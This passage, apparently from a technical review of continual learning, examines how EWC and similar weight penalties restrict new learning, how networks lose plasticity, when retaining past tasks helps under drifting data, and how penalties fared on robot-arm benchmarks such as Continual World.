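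Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Affect and Effect*. At the penalised solution, the slope of B's loss has to balance the pull of the penalty, so they conclude that training reaches B's own optimum only if λ is zero or the two optima coincide. (Strictly, the optima may also differ in parameters with zero importance, though exact zeros are rare.) They also studied models that classify emotions from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), with each new person as a new task, and found that successive people's data still pushed the weights in conflicting directions under EWC.

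They add that the penalty grows as the optima move apart, which further reduces plasticity. In the quadratic example, the first parameter covers 9% of the distance to B's optimum however far away that optimum is, but the remaining loss grows with the square of the distance. Moving B's optimum to (2, 2) raises the remaining loss from 0.42 to 1.67.

### Penalties add up

EWC's importance weights add up over tasks. Suppose many more tasks follow B, each with curvature 1 in both directions. The second parameter, which started out almost unconstrained, moves 91% of the way to B's optimum, but only 48% of the way to the optimum on the third task and about 10% on the eleventh. This is reasonable if all eleven tasks matter equally, since each should then have roughly equal influence, but it increasingly hinders learning if the newest task matters most.

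The decay factor in online EWC limits this growth. But with the factor of 0.9 that Peire and colleagues used, the second parameter's importance still climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This parameter was nearly free at first, but it becomes as hard to change as the one that EWC protected from the start. This supports Peire and colleagues' warning that online EWC can still over-constrain a network.

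In experiments that trained a model on one person at a time, parameter importance grew roughly linearly with each new person, though less regularly under online EWC. The weights changed much less for later people than for earlier ones. Higher importance correlated with smaller weight changes for SI and MAS on both data sets, and for EWC on one. This is consistent with protection blocking new learning but doesn't prove it, because the weights would also change less if the model already suited the next person.

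### Solutions that the penalty rules out

In the first example, the penalty matched task A's loss exactly, so the compromise came from a real conflict between the tasks. In a neural network, the penalty only approximates that loss, so it can block a solution that would work well on both tasks.

One cause is that EWC ignores how parameters interact. Suppose A's loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters, so that $L_A = 5(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves A's loss unchanged. If B's optimum is at (1, −1), that point minimises both losses, so the tasks don't conflict. But EWC penalises changes to each parameter separately, using a curvature of 10 for both, so training stops at (0.09, −0.09). B's loss falls only from 1.0 to 0.83.

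A quadratic penalty can also discourage good solutions that are far from the old weights. A's true loss may rise as the weights leave the old solution and then fall again in another good region, but the penalty keeps rising. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections moves the weights a long way without changing any prediction. If one protected parameter has an importance weight of 10 and a second good value 3 units from its old one, the penalty there is 45 at λ = 1, even if A's actual loss is zero.

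Methods like EWC describe an old task's loss using information gathered at the old solution, so they rely on the solutions to all tasks being fairly close together. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this the locality assumption in *Local vs Global continual learning*. To break this assumption, they raised the learning rate, which makes the weights move further. On five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, going from the lowest rate to the highest raised replay's final average accuracy from 79% to 92%, while EWC's fell from 62% to 54%. On two other benchmarks, EWC gained 4 or 5 points, but replay gained 10 and 14.

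This experiment is weaker evidence about new learning than it seems. Adding the reported forgetting back to the final accuracy gives EWC's accuracy just after learning each CIFAR-10 task, which was about 94% at the lowest rate and 98% at the highest. EWC therefore learned the new tasks well but then failed to protect them. The result shows that the quadratic approximation works poorly far from the old solution, but it doesn't show that the approximation kept the network from finding a better solution.

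It is uncertain how often good joint solutions lie out of reach. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested the approximation by moving the weights of trained networks a controlled distance from their solutions. The approximation stayed accurate reasonably far from the solutions, but failed beyond that. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) found that the region where it holds was large enough for networks to learn many tasks without interference. But when the experimenters removed all structure shared between two tasks, they could no longer find a joint solution connected to the first task's solution by a straight low-loss path. Distance is therefore probably a minor obstacle for related tasks and a more serious one for tasks with little in common.

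### Stiff penalties and small steps

Even when the penalised optimum is a good one, training may be slow to reach it. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter by the learning rate η times the slope. If the new task has curvature $h$ along a parameter and the penalty adds $\lambda F$, each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta(h + \lambda F)$. The distance shrinks only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{h + \lambda F}.$$

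The parameter with the highest curvature sets this limit for the whole network, because plain gradient descent uses one learning rate everywhere. If λ is raised to 100 in the example, the protected parameter's total curvature becomes 1,001, so η must stay below about 0.002. A third parameter with curvature 1 and zero importance could, on its own, reach its optimum in a single step with η = 1, but at a rate of 0.002 it needs about 350 steps just to halve the distance. Under a fixed training budget, the network may therefore fail to learn things that the penalty does not restrict.

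Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, ran into this problem when training networks to recognise fifty objects that arrived in nine batches. They point out that the penalty's correction overshoots a weight's old value once $\eta\lambda F$ exceeds 1, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the penalty strength and $F$ the weight's importance. The overshoots still shrink while this product is below 2, but summed importances keep rising and can eventually make training diverge. Lowering $\lambda$ to suit the largest importance leaves moderately important weights with too little protection.

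Maltoni and Lomonaco averaged the importances over batches, capped them at a maximum, and kept λ below 1/(η × maximum). In one network they set the cap at 0.001, and only about one weight in a thousand had reached it after the third batch. So a few weights can force a low learning rate on all the others. Without such changes, they found that EWC, SI and LwF either did not learn consistently from batch to batch or forgot too much.

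*Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) reports the same trouble with EWC in convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks, where some importances became extremely large and the gradients exploded. It proposes replacing the stiffness $\lambda F$ with

$$\frac{\lambda F}{1 + \eta\lambda F},$$

which never exceeds 1/η, however large $F$ becomes. It also describes a quieter failure, in which the penalty's gradient is several orders of magnitude larger than the new task's gradient and accuracy drops.

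The limit above applies to plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so one stiff parameter need not slow the others nearly as much. If EWC learns slowly, a researcher should therefore check the optimiser and learning rate before concluding that the tasks conflict.

### Limited capacity

Some trade-off is unavoidable if the network is too small for everything it has to learn. Chen and colleagues accept this, but they don't think a trade-off is unavoidable for a model that could learn all the tasks together.

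Lanzillotta and colleagues show that, under a quadratic approximation, a network that has forgotten nothing so far can avoid forgetting on the next task only by moving in directions where the average curvature of the old losses is zero. If that curvature is nonzero in every direction, the network must either forget something or leave its parameters unchanged.

Large networks usually have many flat directions. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite evidence that most directions around a trained network's solution are nearly flat, and in their own experiments the number of directions in use grew more slowly than the number of tasks. But EWC can run out of free parameters long before the network runs out of flat directions. In the earlier example, A depended only on the sum of the two parameters, so it used one direction out of two, yet both parameters had an importance of 10.

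A strong penalty may also use up capacity faster. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) trained a small two-layer network to imitate another network on successive tasks. The stronger the EWC penalty, the more the network tended to use new hidden units instead of reusing old ones. This lets the network learn without changing protected weights while spare units remain, but it reduces the sharing between tasks that forward transfer depends on and leaves fewer units for later tasks.

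### Loss of plasticity without any penalty

A network can also become worse at learning when no penalty limits changes to its weights. This loss of plasticity is easy to mistake for the effect of a penalty, since both make later tasks harder to learn.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens (words or word fragments). They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. The training included weight decay but no penalty for departing from earlier weights. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

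The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh cycle and then began to decline. Larger models held out longer, and the researchers fitted the onset with

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269},$$

where $T$ is the number of language blocks trained on and $P$ the number of parameters. For a billion parameters this predicts a decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of their largest model, and the fit has visible outliers. The changes were also modest. The largest model's score improved by more than 1.5% before it turned.

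Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on all eight languages mixed together. With mixed training, the 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting point at 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

Researchers disagree about what causes neural networks to lose plasticity. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman, 2026) lists three causes that Dohare and colleagues proposed in 2024: units that stop responding, weights that grow steadily, and a falling effective rank.

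**Inactive units.** A unit that is active for almost no inputs receives almost no gradient, so its weights stop changing and the network has less to learn with. In the 53-million-parameter language model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, meaning their average activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though its share of dormant units stopped rising. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) also cites earlier findings that the number of dead units does not reliably indicate lost plasticity.

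*SingularClip* (2026) explains how growing weights can slow learning in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Because the weights are also twice as large, the same learning rate changes them by only a quarter as much relative to their size. The language models fit this explanation only partly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that average weight size rose in the 53-million-parameter model while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and fell in the 106-million-parameter model for twelve cycles after that model's learning had begun to decline.

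Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's internal features vary. If it falls, many features carry the same information, so a new task has less variety to build on. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that ordinary training encourages this. Late in training, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, which helps on a fixed set of classes but leaves the features varying in fewer directions. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several warning signs on a sequence of ImageNet tasks. Effective rank ordered the training methods correctly, while the spectral norm, the most a layer can stretch its input, was less consistent.

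These may be symptoms of a more general problem. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) add a fourth possible cause, a loss surface that becomes too sharply curved for stable training on new data. They prove that if the columns of each weight matrix stay close to perpendicular and of unit length, then curvature stays limited, units stay active and rank stays high. The proofs assume idealised inputs and show only that this condition is sufficient, so a network could drift away from it and still learn well.

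Attempts to reverse the damage give mixed evidence too. Coetzer and colleagues reset the smallest 5% to 25% of a pre-trained network's weights before fine-tuning it. On the smallest of their three networks, this raised accuracy on a texture data set from 57.9% to 60.4%. It made no statistically significant difference on brain scans or pictures of fruit. They picked the best of twelve variants for each comparison, so even the gain on textures is weak evidence that resetting helps.

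### Telling the two apart

To test whether the penalty or a loss of plasticity is blocking new learning, researchers can copy the trained model, remove the penalty, train the copy on the new task, and compare it with a newly initialised network of the same design trained on that task. All the weights must be free to change, and both networks need the same data, the same training time and equally careful tuning of the learning rate.

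Suppose the model reaches 60% on the new task with its penalty, the copy reaches 80% without it, and the fresh network reaches 75%. The penalty would then account for a loss of 20 points, and the inherited weights would be a better starting point than random ones. If the copy reached only 62%, the penalty would account for 2 points and the main problem would be the inherited weights. Testing a copy of a model fine-tuned on the same earlier tasks without a penalty would then show whether the penalty had helped to produce those poor weights or long training alone had produced them. A penalty could even slow the loss of plasticity, since pulling weights towards their initial values is a known remedy.

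This test can miss lost plasticity when the old tasks resemble the new one. A copy may beat the fresh network by reusing old features, even though it has become worse at changing its weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese partly to limit this advantage, but their larger models still improved for several cycles before declining. They compared each model with itself after its first cycle, so their results show a decline over time but not whether the older models had become worse than a fresh network.

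In *NeuMoSync*, Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) briefly trained snapshots of each model on the next task and compared them with the same model started from random weights. One baseline combined EWC with a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values. On permuted digits, its average accuracy early in training was 25.5% after previous tasks and 12.1% from random weights, so earlier training clearly helped. On pairs of ImageNet classes, the figures were 71.6% and 72.5%, a difference well within the noise. Because this baseline contains two penalties, isolating EWC's effect would also require snapshots with the EWC term switched on and off.

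## Why does remembering the past not prepare a model for unseen data?

Staying close to earlier solutions prepares a model for later data only if the later data resemble the earlier data. If the data keep shifting in one direction, the regularisation penalty holds the model near the earlier solutions, while the solution for the next distribution is even further away. This can happen even when the network has lost none of its plasticity, and it can be shown with a one-parameter model.

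### A steadily moving optimum

As an illustration, suppose the best value of a parameter θ rises by $v$ each period, so that it equals $vt$ in period $t$. The learner minimises

$$\frac{h}{2}(\theta - vt)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - \theta_{t-1})^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss on current data and $\theta_{t-1}$ is the previous solution. If the learner ends a period a distance $L$ behind the optimum, the next optimum is $L + v$ away. Training leaves a fraction $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$ of that distance, so the lag is steady when

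$$L = \frac{\lambda}{h+\lambda}(L+v), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad L = \frac{\lambda v}{h}.$$

With λ = h, the learner is always one period's movement behind. These are the squared errors in units of $v^2$:

| Data | No penalty | λ = h |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods old | 4 | 1 |
| Current | 0 | 1 |
| Next period | 1 | 4 |

Performance improves on past data but gets worse on present and future data. Longer training would not help, because the learner has already reached the minimum of its objective. A forgetting score would be perfect, because the error on the data from two periods ago was 1 just after training on them and is still 1.

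Neither learner extrapolates. A learner that continued the line through the last two optima would have no error on the next period. The previous solution carries information about the direction in which the optimum is moving, but the penalty pulls the parameter in the opposite direction.

### Accumulated penalties

Under EWC, the lag grows because penalties add up over tasks. If every period has the same curvature and counts equally, Huszár's single accumulated penalty puts each solution at the mean of all the optima so far, so the lag is $v(t-1)/2$.

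After ten periods, the optimum is at $10v$ and the learner is at $5.5v$. The learner's average squared error over those ten periods is $8.25v^2$, compared with $28.5v^2$ for fine-tuning. No other value of θ has a lower average, so the method works as designed. In the eleventh period, however, the learner's squared error is $30.25v^2$, compared with $v^2$ for fine-tuning.

EWC's original form, which counts early data more than once, does even worse. Its solution in this example is $v(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1t)$, which is only $2.93v$ after ten periods.

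In most of these cases, the lag is $v$ times the average age of the optima that the solution averages over. With a constant penalty of λ = h, the latest optimum has a weight of ½, the one before it ¼, then ⅛, and the average age is one period. With Huszár's accumulated penalty, the average age is $(t-1)/2$, which keeps growing. The decay factor γ in online EWC limits it to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten periods when γ is 0.9. *Progress & Compress* (2018) introduced that decay to make room for new tasks in a model of fixed capacity, not to limit the lag.

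The same problem can arise without EWC's approximations. In *BAM*, Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) warn that ordinary Bayesian updating adapts slowly when the environment changes and can converge confidently to the wrong value. The one-parameter model shows why, since the stiffness rises with every period even as the solution falls further behind. Nassar and colleagues also object to simply discarding old data, because many environments return to earlier states.

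### An optimum that only fluctuates

Now suppose the optimum has no trend and varies independently around a fixed mean, with variance $\sigma^2$. A fine-tuned model fits the latest fluctuation, and the next optimum fluctuates independently, so the expected squared error on the next period is $2\sigma^2$. With λ = h, the penalty averages out much of the noise, which reduces the solution's variance around the mean to $\sigma^2/3$ and the expected error on the next period to $1.33\sigma^2$. The accumulated penalty reduces this error further, to $1.1\sigma^2$ after ten periods.

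The price is an expected error of $0.33\sigma^2$ on current data, where fine-tuning has none. In-distribution performance gets worse while zero-shot forward transfer improves.

The resulting prediction is that penalties hurt forward transfer when the data follow a trend and help when they fluctuate. If they do both, the expected squared error on the next period is

$$v^2(1+r)^2 + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{1+2r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{h}.$$

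A weak penalty helps only if σ exceeds $v$, and λ = h is the best strength only if σ is about 4.2 times $v$. So even when the trend is modest, a weak penalty is better than a strong one. A later section tests this prediction on TiC-LM, a benchmark of dated web text with fast-changing and slow-changing domains.

In an intermediate case, the optimum takes a random step each period and never returns to a fixed mean. If the steps have variance $s$, the expected squared error on the next period is $s$ for fine-tuning and $1.33s$ for a constant penalty of λ = h. For the accumulated penalty, it is $3.85s$ after ten periods and keeps rising.

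Research on optimisers has found the same trade-off. In the one-parameter model, the fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ acts as a step size, so a stronger penalty means a smaller step. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds the error of a learner that follows a moving target, and finds that larger steps reduce the error due to lag but increase the error due to noise. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) separates the two regimes by the ratio of drift to noise. Momentum, which makes an optimiser continue in its recent direction, involves a similar trade-off. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026), strong momentum made an optimiser lag behind a drifting optimum, while mild momentum with small steps could help by averaging out noise.

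Two theoretical results on linear regression support the prediction that penalties can help when tasks follow no trend, so that old solutions never become systematically out of date. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) proves that a uniform penalty reduces the effect of noisy labels, including when each task's true solution is drawn independently from one distribution. The best fixed strength grows with the number of tasks $T$ as $T/\ln T$. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) studies tasks that arrive in random order and share at least one perfect solution. With a suitably increasing penalty, the loss after $k$ tasks falls as $1/k$, the best rate any continual-learning method can achieve in that setting. The best previous guarantee was $1/k^{1/4}$.

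### Transfer efficiency

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general theory of this trade-off so far. It evaluates a learner by its average lifelong error, which is the average of its errors on each next observation over its lifetime. Remembering old tasks therefore improves this measure only if it helps the learner with later observations.

Transfer efficiency compares two learners that do the same amount of computation per step. The joint learner trains on a mixture of all the tasks seen so far and keeps its weights from one task to the next. The reset learner trains only on the current task and starts each one from fresh initial weights. Transfer efficiency on task $k$ is the reset learner's average error during the task minus the joint learner's, so a positive value means that retention helped.

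It splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TE}^k = -I^k + \left(\delta^k_{\text{reset}} - \delta^k_{\text{joint}}\right).$$

The instability $I^k$ is how much worse the joint learner would be on the current task if both learners trained to convergence. The transient error $\delta^k$ is how far a learner's error is above its own final level, averaged over training. A joint learner usually starts closer to a good solution, so it has the smaller transient error, but conflicting old tasks may leave it with a worse final solution.

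### The critical task duration

Instability does not depend on how long a task lasts, whereas an early advantage counts for less as the task gets longer. If the average instability $\bar I$ is positive, there is consequently a task length beyond which retention does more harm than good:

$$N_{\max} = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{reset}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{joint}}}{\bar I}.$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the transient error summed over a task's steps and averaged over tasks. Suppose the reset learner accumulates 300 units of excess error per task, the joint learner accumulates 60, and the instability is 0.08. The critical duration is (300 − 60)/0.08 = 3,000 steps. Retention lowers the average error by 0.16 when each task lasts 1,000 steps, but raises the error by 0.04 when each task lasts 6,000.

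The result assumes that tasks have equal length and known boundaries, that both learners converge, and that the accumulated transient error grows more slowly than the task length. If instability is zero or negative, the theory does not predict a point at which retention must become harmful.

More detailed results require quadratic losses, small constant learning steps and steady gradient noise. The main derivation also assumes that the tasks' curvatures share principal directions and are positive in every direction, but an appendix removes both assumptions. Instability then comes partly from bias, because the joint solution is a compromise between tasks. The rest comes from the extra gradient noise that mixing tasks adds, which shrinks with larger batches and smaller steps.

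How fast the instability grows depends on how the tasks' optima move. It stays bounded if they scatter around a fixed mean, grows in proportion to the number of tasks if they follow a random walk, and grows with the square of that number if they move steadily in one direction. If all the tasks share one optimum, the instability is zero.

For a random walk with very many tasks, the critical duration does not depend on the size of the drift. Larger steps make the joint solution worse, but they also move the optimum further from the reset learner's starting point, and the two effects cancel. This result depends on the choice of baseline. A fine-tuned model starts from the previous task's solution, only one random step from the new optimum, so the distance it must move does not grow over time, while the joint learner's instability does. The critical duration measured against fine-tuning should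 therefore shrink as tasks accumulate.

### The experiments

Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues tested the theory on three benchmarks. CLEAR contains photographs from 2004 to 2014, divided by year. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated image sets: cars, aircraft, textures, food and pets. MT10 has ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. The figures are accuracies or success rates averaged over all of training.

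| Benchmark | Reset learner | Joint learner | Transfer efficiency | Estimated instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 46.5% | 68.1% | +21.6 points | −0.02 |
| MD5 | 47.0% | 43.0% | −4.0 points | 0.02 |
| MT10 | 51.4% | 27.4% | −24.0 points | 0.25 |

The signs match the theory, but two features of the design probably hurt the joint learner's performance. On MD5, the tasks shared one output layer with 30 units, so the same unit had to represent a type of car in one task and a breed of pet in another. On MT10, the joint learner spread the same number of updates over up to ten tasks, so fewer went to the current one.

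On CLEAR, increasing training from 3,000 to 12,000 steps per task reduced the joint learner's advantage from 21.6 points to 10. The theory predicts that the advantage shrinks in inverse proportion to training length once the learners converge, which would have left about 5 points. The reset learner was still improving when each task ended, which may explain the slower decline. Retention was already harmful at the shortest duration tested on MD5 and MT10 and remained helpful at every duration tested on CLEAR, so none of the three benchmarks showed it changing from helpful to harmful as tasks got longer.

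In more controlled tests on CIFAR-10, scrambling all the pixels differently for each task produced almost no instability (0.001 ± 0.004), while randomly changing half the training labels produced an instability of 0.137. A large network can apparently learn several very different kinds of image with little conflict, but it cannot give two different answers to the same image. The one-parameter model lacks this capacity, so it exaggerates the harm from changes that a large network can handle. It is a better guide when the right answer to the same input changes over time.

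Instability also depends on the learner. In simulations, two deep linear networks could represent the same functions, but their instabilities differed by several orders of magnitude because their weights and learning rates were scaled differently.

### Keeping only recent tasks

If neither full retention nor a fresh start is always best, a learner can keep part of the past. The window algorithm trains on a mixture of the last $W$ tasks and carries the model's weights forward. It is equivalent to fine-tuning when $W = 1$ and to joint training when the window is unlimited.

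| How the optima move | Best window |
|---|---|
| Scatter around a fixed mean | All past tasks |
| Random walk | A limited number of recent tasks |
| Steady trend | The current task only |

For a random walk, a longer window makes the target more out of date, but the target also moves less from one task to the next, so the learner has less catching up to do. The cost is roughly $c_1NW + c_2/W$, where $N$ is the task length and the constants depend on the data and the optimiser. It is lowest at

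$$W^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1N}}.$$

In the simulations, the best window fell from 173 tasks when each task lasted one step to 17 at ten steps, 2 at a hundred and 1 at a thousand. It fell faster than the formula implies because a learner with very short tasks also starts each one before it has finished learning the last. With the best window, the algorithm matched or beat both the joint and reset learners at every duration tested.

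These simulations used linear models with a known kind of drift. A real system would have to estimate the drift, and a fixed window would become wrong if the drift changed. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues present the window as the simplest form of what they call predictive continual learning, in which the learner trains on an explicit prediction of future data.

*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) describes a similar idea without replay. Its method keeps a distribution over weights that reflects only the last $N$ tasks, so older data gradually stops constraining the weights.

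### How far the theory applies to penalties

The theory covers joint training, and the experiments did not include EWC or any other weight penalty. The strongest reason to extend the theory to EWC is that EWC's penalty approximates the old loss. When the losses are quadratic with equal curvature, minimising the accumulated penalty gives the same solution as joint training, the mean of past optima. The bias part of instability therefore applies to EWC unchanged, including the bias's growth under a trend.

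Unlike a joint learner, a penalised learner uses current data for every update, so it avoids the noise from mixing tasks and the reduced practice on each task that probably hurt the joint learner on MT10. But it also has fewer examples to learn from. Joint training on CLEAR could use up to ten years of photographs, while a penalised learner has only the current year's. The large gain from joint training on CLEAR is therefore evidence for retaining data, but it gives little evidence about whether EWC would help there.

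The reset baseline matters even more here because much of the joint learner's head start may come simply from keeping its weights, which fine-tuning does too. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues left this comparison to future work. In the one-parameter model with a steady trend, a penalised learner both starts and finishes each period further from the new optimum than a fine-tuned one, so the penalty never helps, whatever the length of the period. If the optimum only fluctuates, the penalised learner starts closer, with an expected squared error of $1.33\sigma^2$ against $2\sigma^2$, but finishes further away, with $0.33\sigma^2$ against 0. Penalties then also have a critical duration, and they lower the average error only when periods are shorter than this.

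The penalty's strength, λ, is also adjustable. If λ is constant and the penalty is anchored only to the latest solution, older tasks get steadily less weight, much as they would under a window with a gradual cutoff. An EWC penalty that accumulates without decay is closer to full joint training, so the problem the theory identifies with trends applies most directly to it.

Finally, the theory concerns performance on incoming data. It holds only that full retention is not always optimal, and joint training remains its standard where memory matters more than real-time performance. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports a similar balance in its experiments. Too little forgetting slowed adaptation, too much made learning unstable, and training was most efficient between the two.

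## Do weight penalties help robots learn the next task?

Weight penalties did not help in the two main robot benchmarks that have tested them. Robots trained with EWC learned new tasks less well than robots trained by plain fine-tuning, and three similar methods did even worse in the one benchmark that included them. The results of a 2026 study were more favourable, but its robots had to adapt to gradual changes in their own bodies rather than learn new tasks. Complications specific to robot learning account for some of the poor scores.

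### Continual World

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World because they thought researchers had focused too much on forgetting. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks in turn, such as using a hammer, closing a tap and unplugging a peg, and then goes through the same ten again. It uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards, and practises each task for a million steps. The network's input is twelve numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. Each of the twenty tasks, including the repeats, has its own output layer. The results below are averages, typically over 20 runs.

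| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Success just after learning (calculated) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

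EWC, MAS, VCL and L2 almost eliminated forgetting, and EWC's final success rate was close to the 0.65 that a network reached by training on all ten tasks at once. But all four had negative forward transfer, meaning they learned new tasks less well than a network starting from scratch. Fine-tuning without a penalty had a forward transfer of 0.20, so earlier training helped with later tasks, but the penalties more than cancelled that benefit. Forward transfer was 0.37 lower with EWC than with fine-tuning, and 0.91 lower with L2.

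PackNet, the parameter-isolation method, forgot nothing and still scored 0.19 on forward transfer, so good retention doesn't have to come with poor transfer. But PackNet doesn't reliably match fine-tuning. Over 20 random orderings of the ten tasks, without the repeats, PackNet averaged −0.04 and fine-tuning averaged 0.17. EWC averaged −0.31 over those orderings, compared with 0.05 for the standard order, so the standard order overstates EWC's typical transfer.

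Penalty strength matters too. Wołczyk and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.01 to 100,000 and kept the value with the best final success rate across all tasks, which was 10,000 for EWC. This favours retention, because nineteen of the twenty tasks are old by the end. A weaker penalty would probably have brought forward transfer closer to fine-tuning's. The scores therefore come from penalties tuned mainly for retention, which is how most people use them. For L2, the best value was the largest one tried, so a wider search might have found a setting that retained more and transferred even less.

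Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer a good method should achieve. For every pair of tasks, they trained a network on one and fine-tuned it on the other. For each task in the sequence, they took the transfer from the most helpful earlier task. The average was 0.46, more than twice what fine-tuning achieved. A method that combined knowledge from several tasks could in principle do better. The estimate is probably a little high, because the largest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true maximum.

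### Learning the same tasks again

EWC's forward transfer was lower on the second pass through the ten tasks than on the first, for every task. The scores average about 0.02 on the first pass and −0.39 on the second. The second pass should have been easier, because EWC had barely forgotten the tasks and was relearning things it could already do.

Accumulating penalties are one possible reason. This version of EWC adds up each weight's importance over tasks, with a minimum of 0.00001 per task. With λ at 10,000, that minimum alone adds 0.1 to each weight's penalty coefficient after every task. By the twentieth task, every protected weight has a coefficient of at least 1.9, however unimportant it is.

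But fine-tuning, which has no penalty, also got worse, falling from 0.32 to 0.08. More than half of EWC's drop could therefore have the same cause. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest a loss of plasticity or interference with how the robot explores.

Conflict between tasks is also a poor explanation for difficulty in relearning a repeated task. The old weights already support a good solution, so a penalty that holds the network near them should do little harm. The new output layer starts from scratch, but it can use features that the network has kept. Something else must have made relearning hard, and the training procedure includes some possible causes.

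### Three tasks in a row

Shorter experiments tested whether remembering a useful task helps with a later one. The robot learned task A, then B, then C, where A was good preparation for C and B was not. If a method protects what the robot learned from A, the robot should learn C almost as well as if it had skipped B.

| Training before task C | Average forward transfer to C |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.57 |
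| B only | 0.06 |
| A then B, fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A then B, PackNet | 0.19 |
| A then B, EWC | 0.08 |
| A then B, replay of all past data | −0.74 |

On average over eight such sequences, EWC barely outperformed a network that had never trained on A. Fine-tuning kept most of the benefit of training on A, even though it does nothing to protect what the network learned there. In one sequence, the robot learned to close a window, then press a handle, then unplug a peg. Fine-tuning scored 0.79 on the peg task, almost the same as without the handle task in between, while EWC scored 0.06.

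A network can apparently lose the ability to perform a task and still keep features that make a related task easier. It can also keep the ability but be too constrained to use it for a new task. However, EWC beat fine-tuning in two of the eight sequences. In one of them, the third task was the same as the first, so remembering should have helped most, but EWC scored only 0.29 and fine-tuning 0.14.

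### How much of this is the penalty's fault?

A method can do badly here even without a weight penalty. Replay kept every past experience, yet its forward transfer was −1.34, far below EWC's. Replay usually does well in image classification, so this suggests a problem specific to the set-up.

Replay may perform poorly partly because data from earlier tasks dilutes data from the current one. By the last task, at most one stored experience in twenty comes from the current task. If training samples the stored experiences evenly, a batch of 512 contains no more than about 26 from the current task, whereas the other methods train on batches of 128 that all come from it. Larger batches improved replay's results, but the results remained poor.

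Wołczyk and colleagues place more emphasis on the critic. Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains an actor network that chooses the robot's actions and a critic network that estimates how much reward those actions will bring. The robot needs the critic only while learning the current task, so there is little reason to preserve its old estimates. The penalties in the table above therefore applied only to the actor, whereas replay kept training both networks on all the old tasks.

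When EWC was also applied to the critic, performance fell far below that of the version with an unpenalised critic, even after a separate search for λ. This is some of the best evidence in the benchmark that a penalty can block learning, because the data, tasks and algorithm stayed the same. EWC's score of −0.17 comes from the better-performing version, which leaves the critic unpenalised. However, that critic must learn from scratch when an old task returns, which may be part of why the second pass went badly.

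Another problem is that, at each change of task, the protocol empties the store of recent experience that soft actor-critic learns from and then has the robot act at random for 10,000 steps. To measure the effect, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network on a task and then restarted training on the same task. Forward transfer averaged only 0.38. It rose to 0.58 when they kept the stored experience, and to 0.61 when they instead skipped the random actions. The problem affects fine-tuning as well as EWC, so it may explain why both fall short of what seems possible, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

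One task, pushing an object to a target, strongly affects the averages. A network trained from scratch succeeds about 74% of the time on average while learning it, and the forward transfer formula magnifies failures on such easy tasks. On the second pass, EWC succeeded about 28% of the time and scored −1.83. Without the two rounds of pushing, EWC's average would rise from −0.19 to −0.06 (the detailed results differ slightly from the main table), and fine-tuning's from 0.20 to 0.27. This task therefore accounts for much of EWC's deficit against training from scratch, but EWC trails fine-tuning even without it.

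### LIBERO

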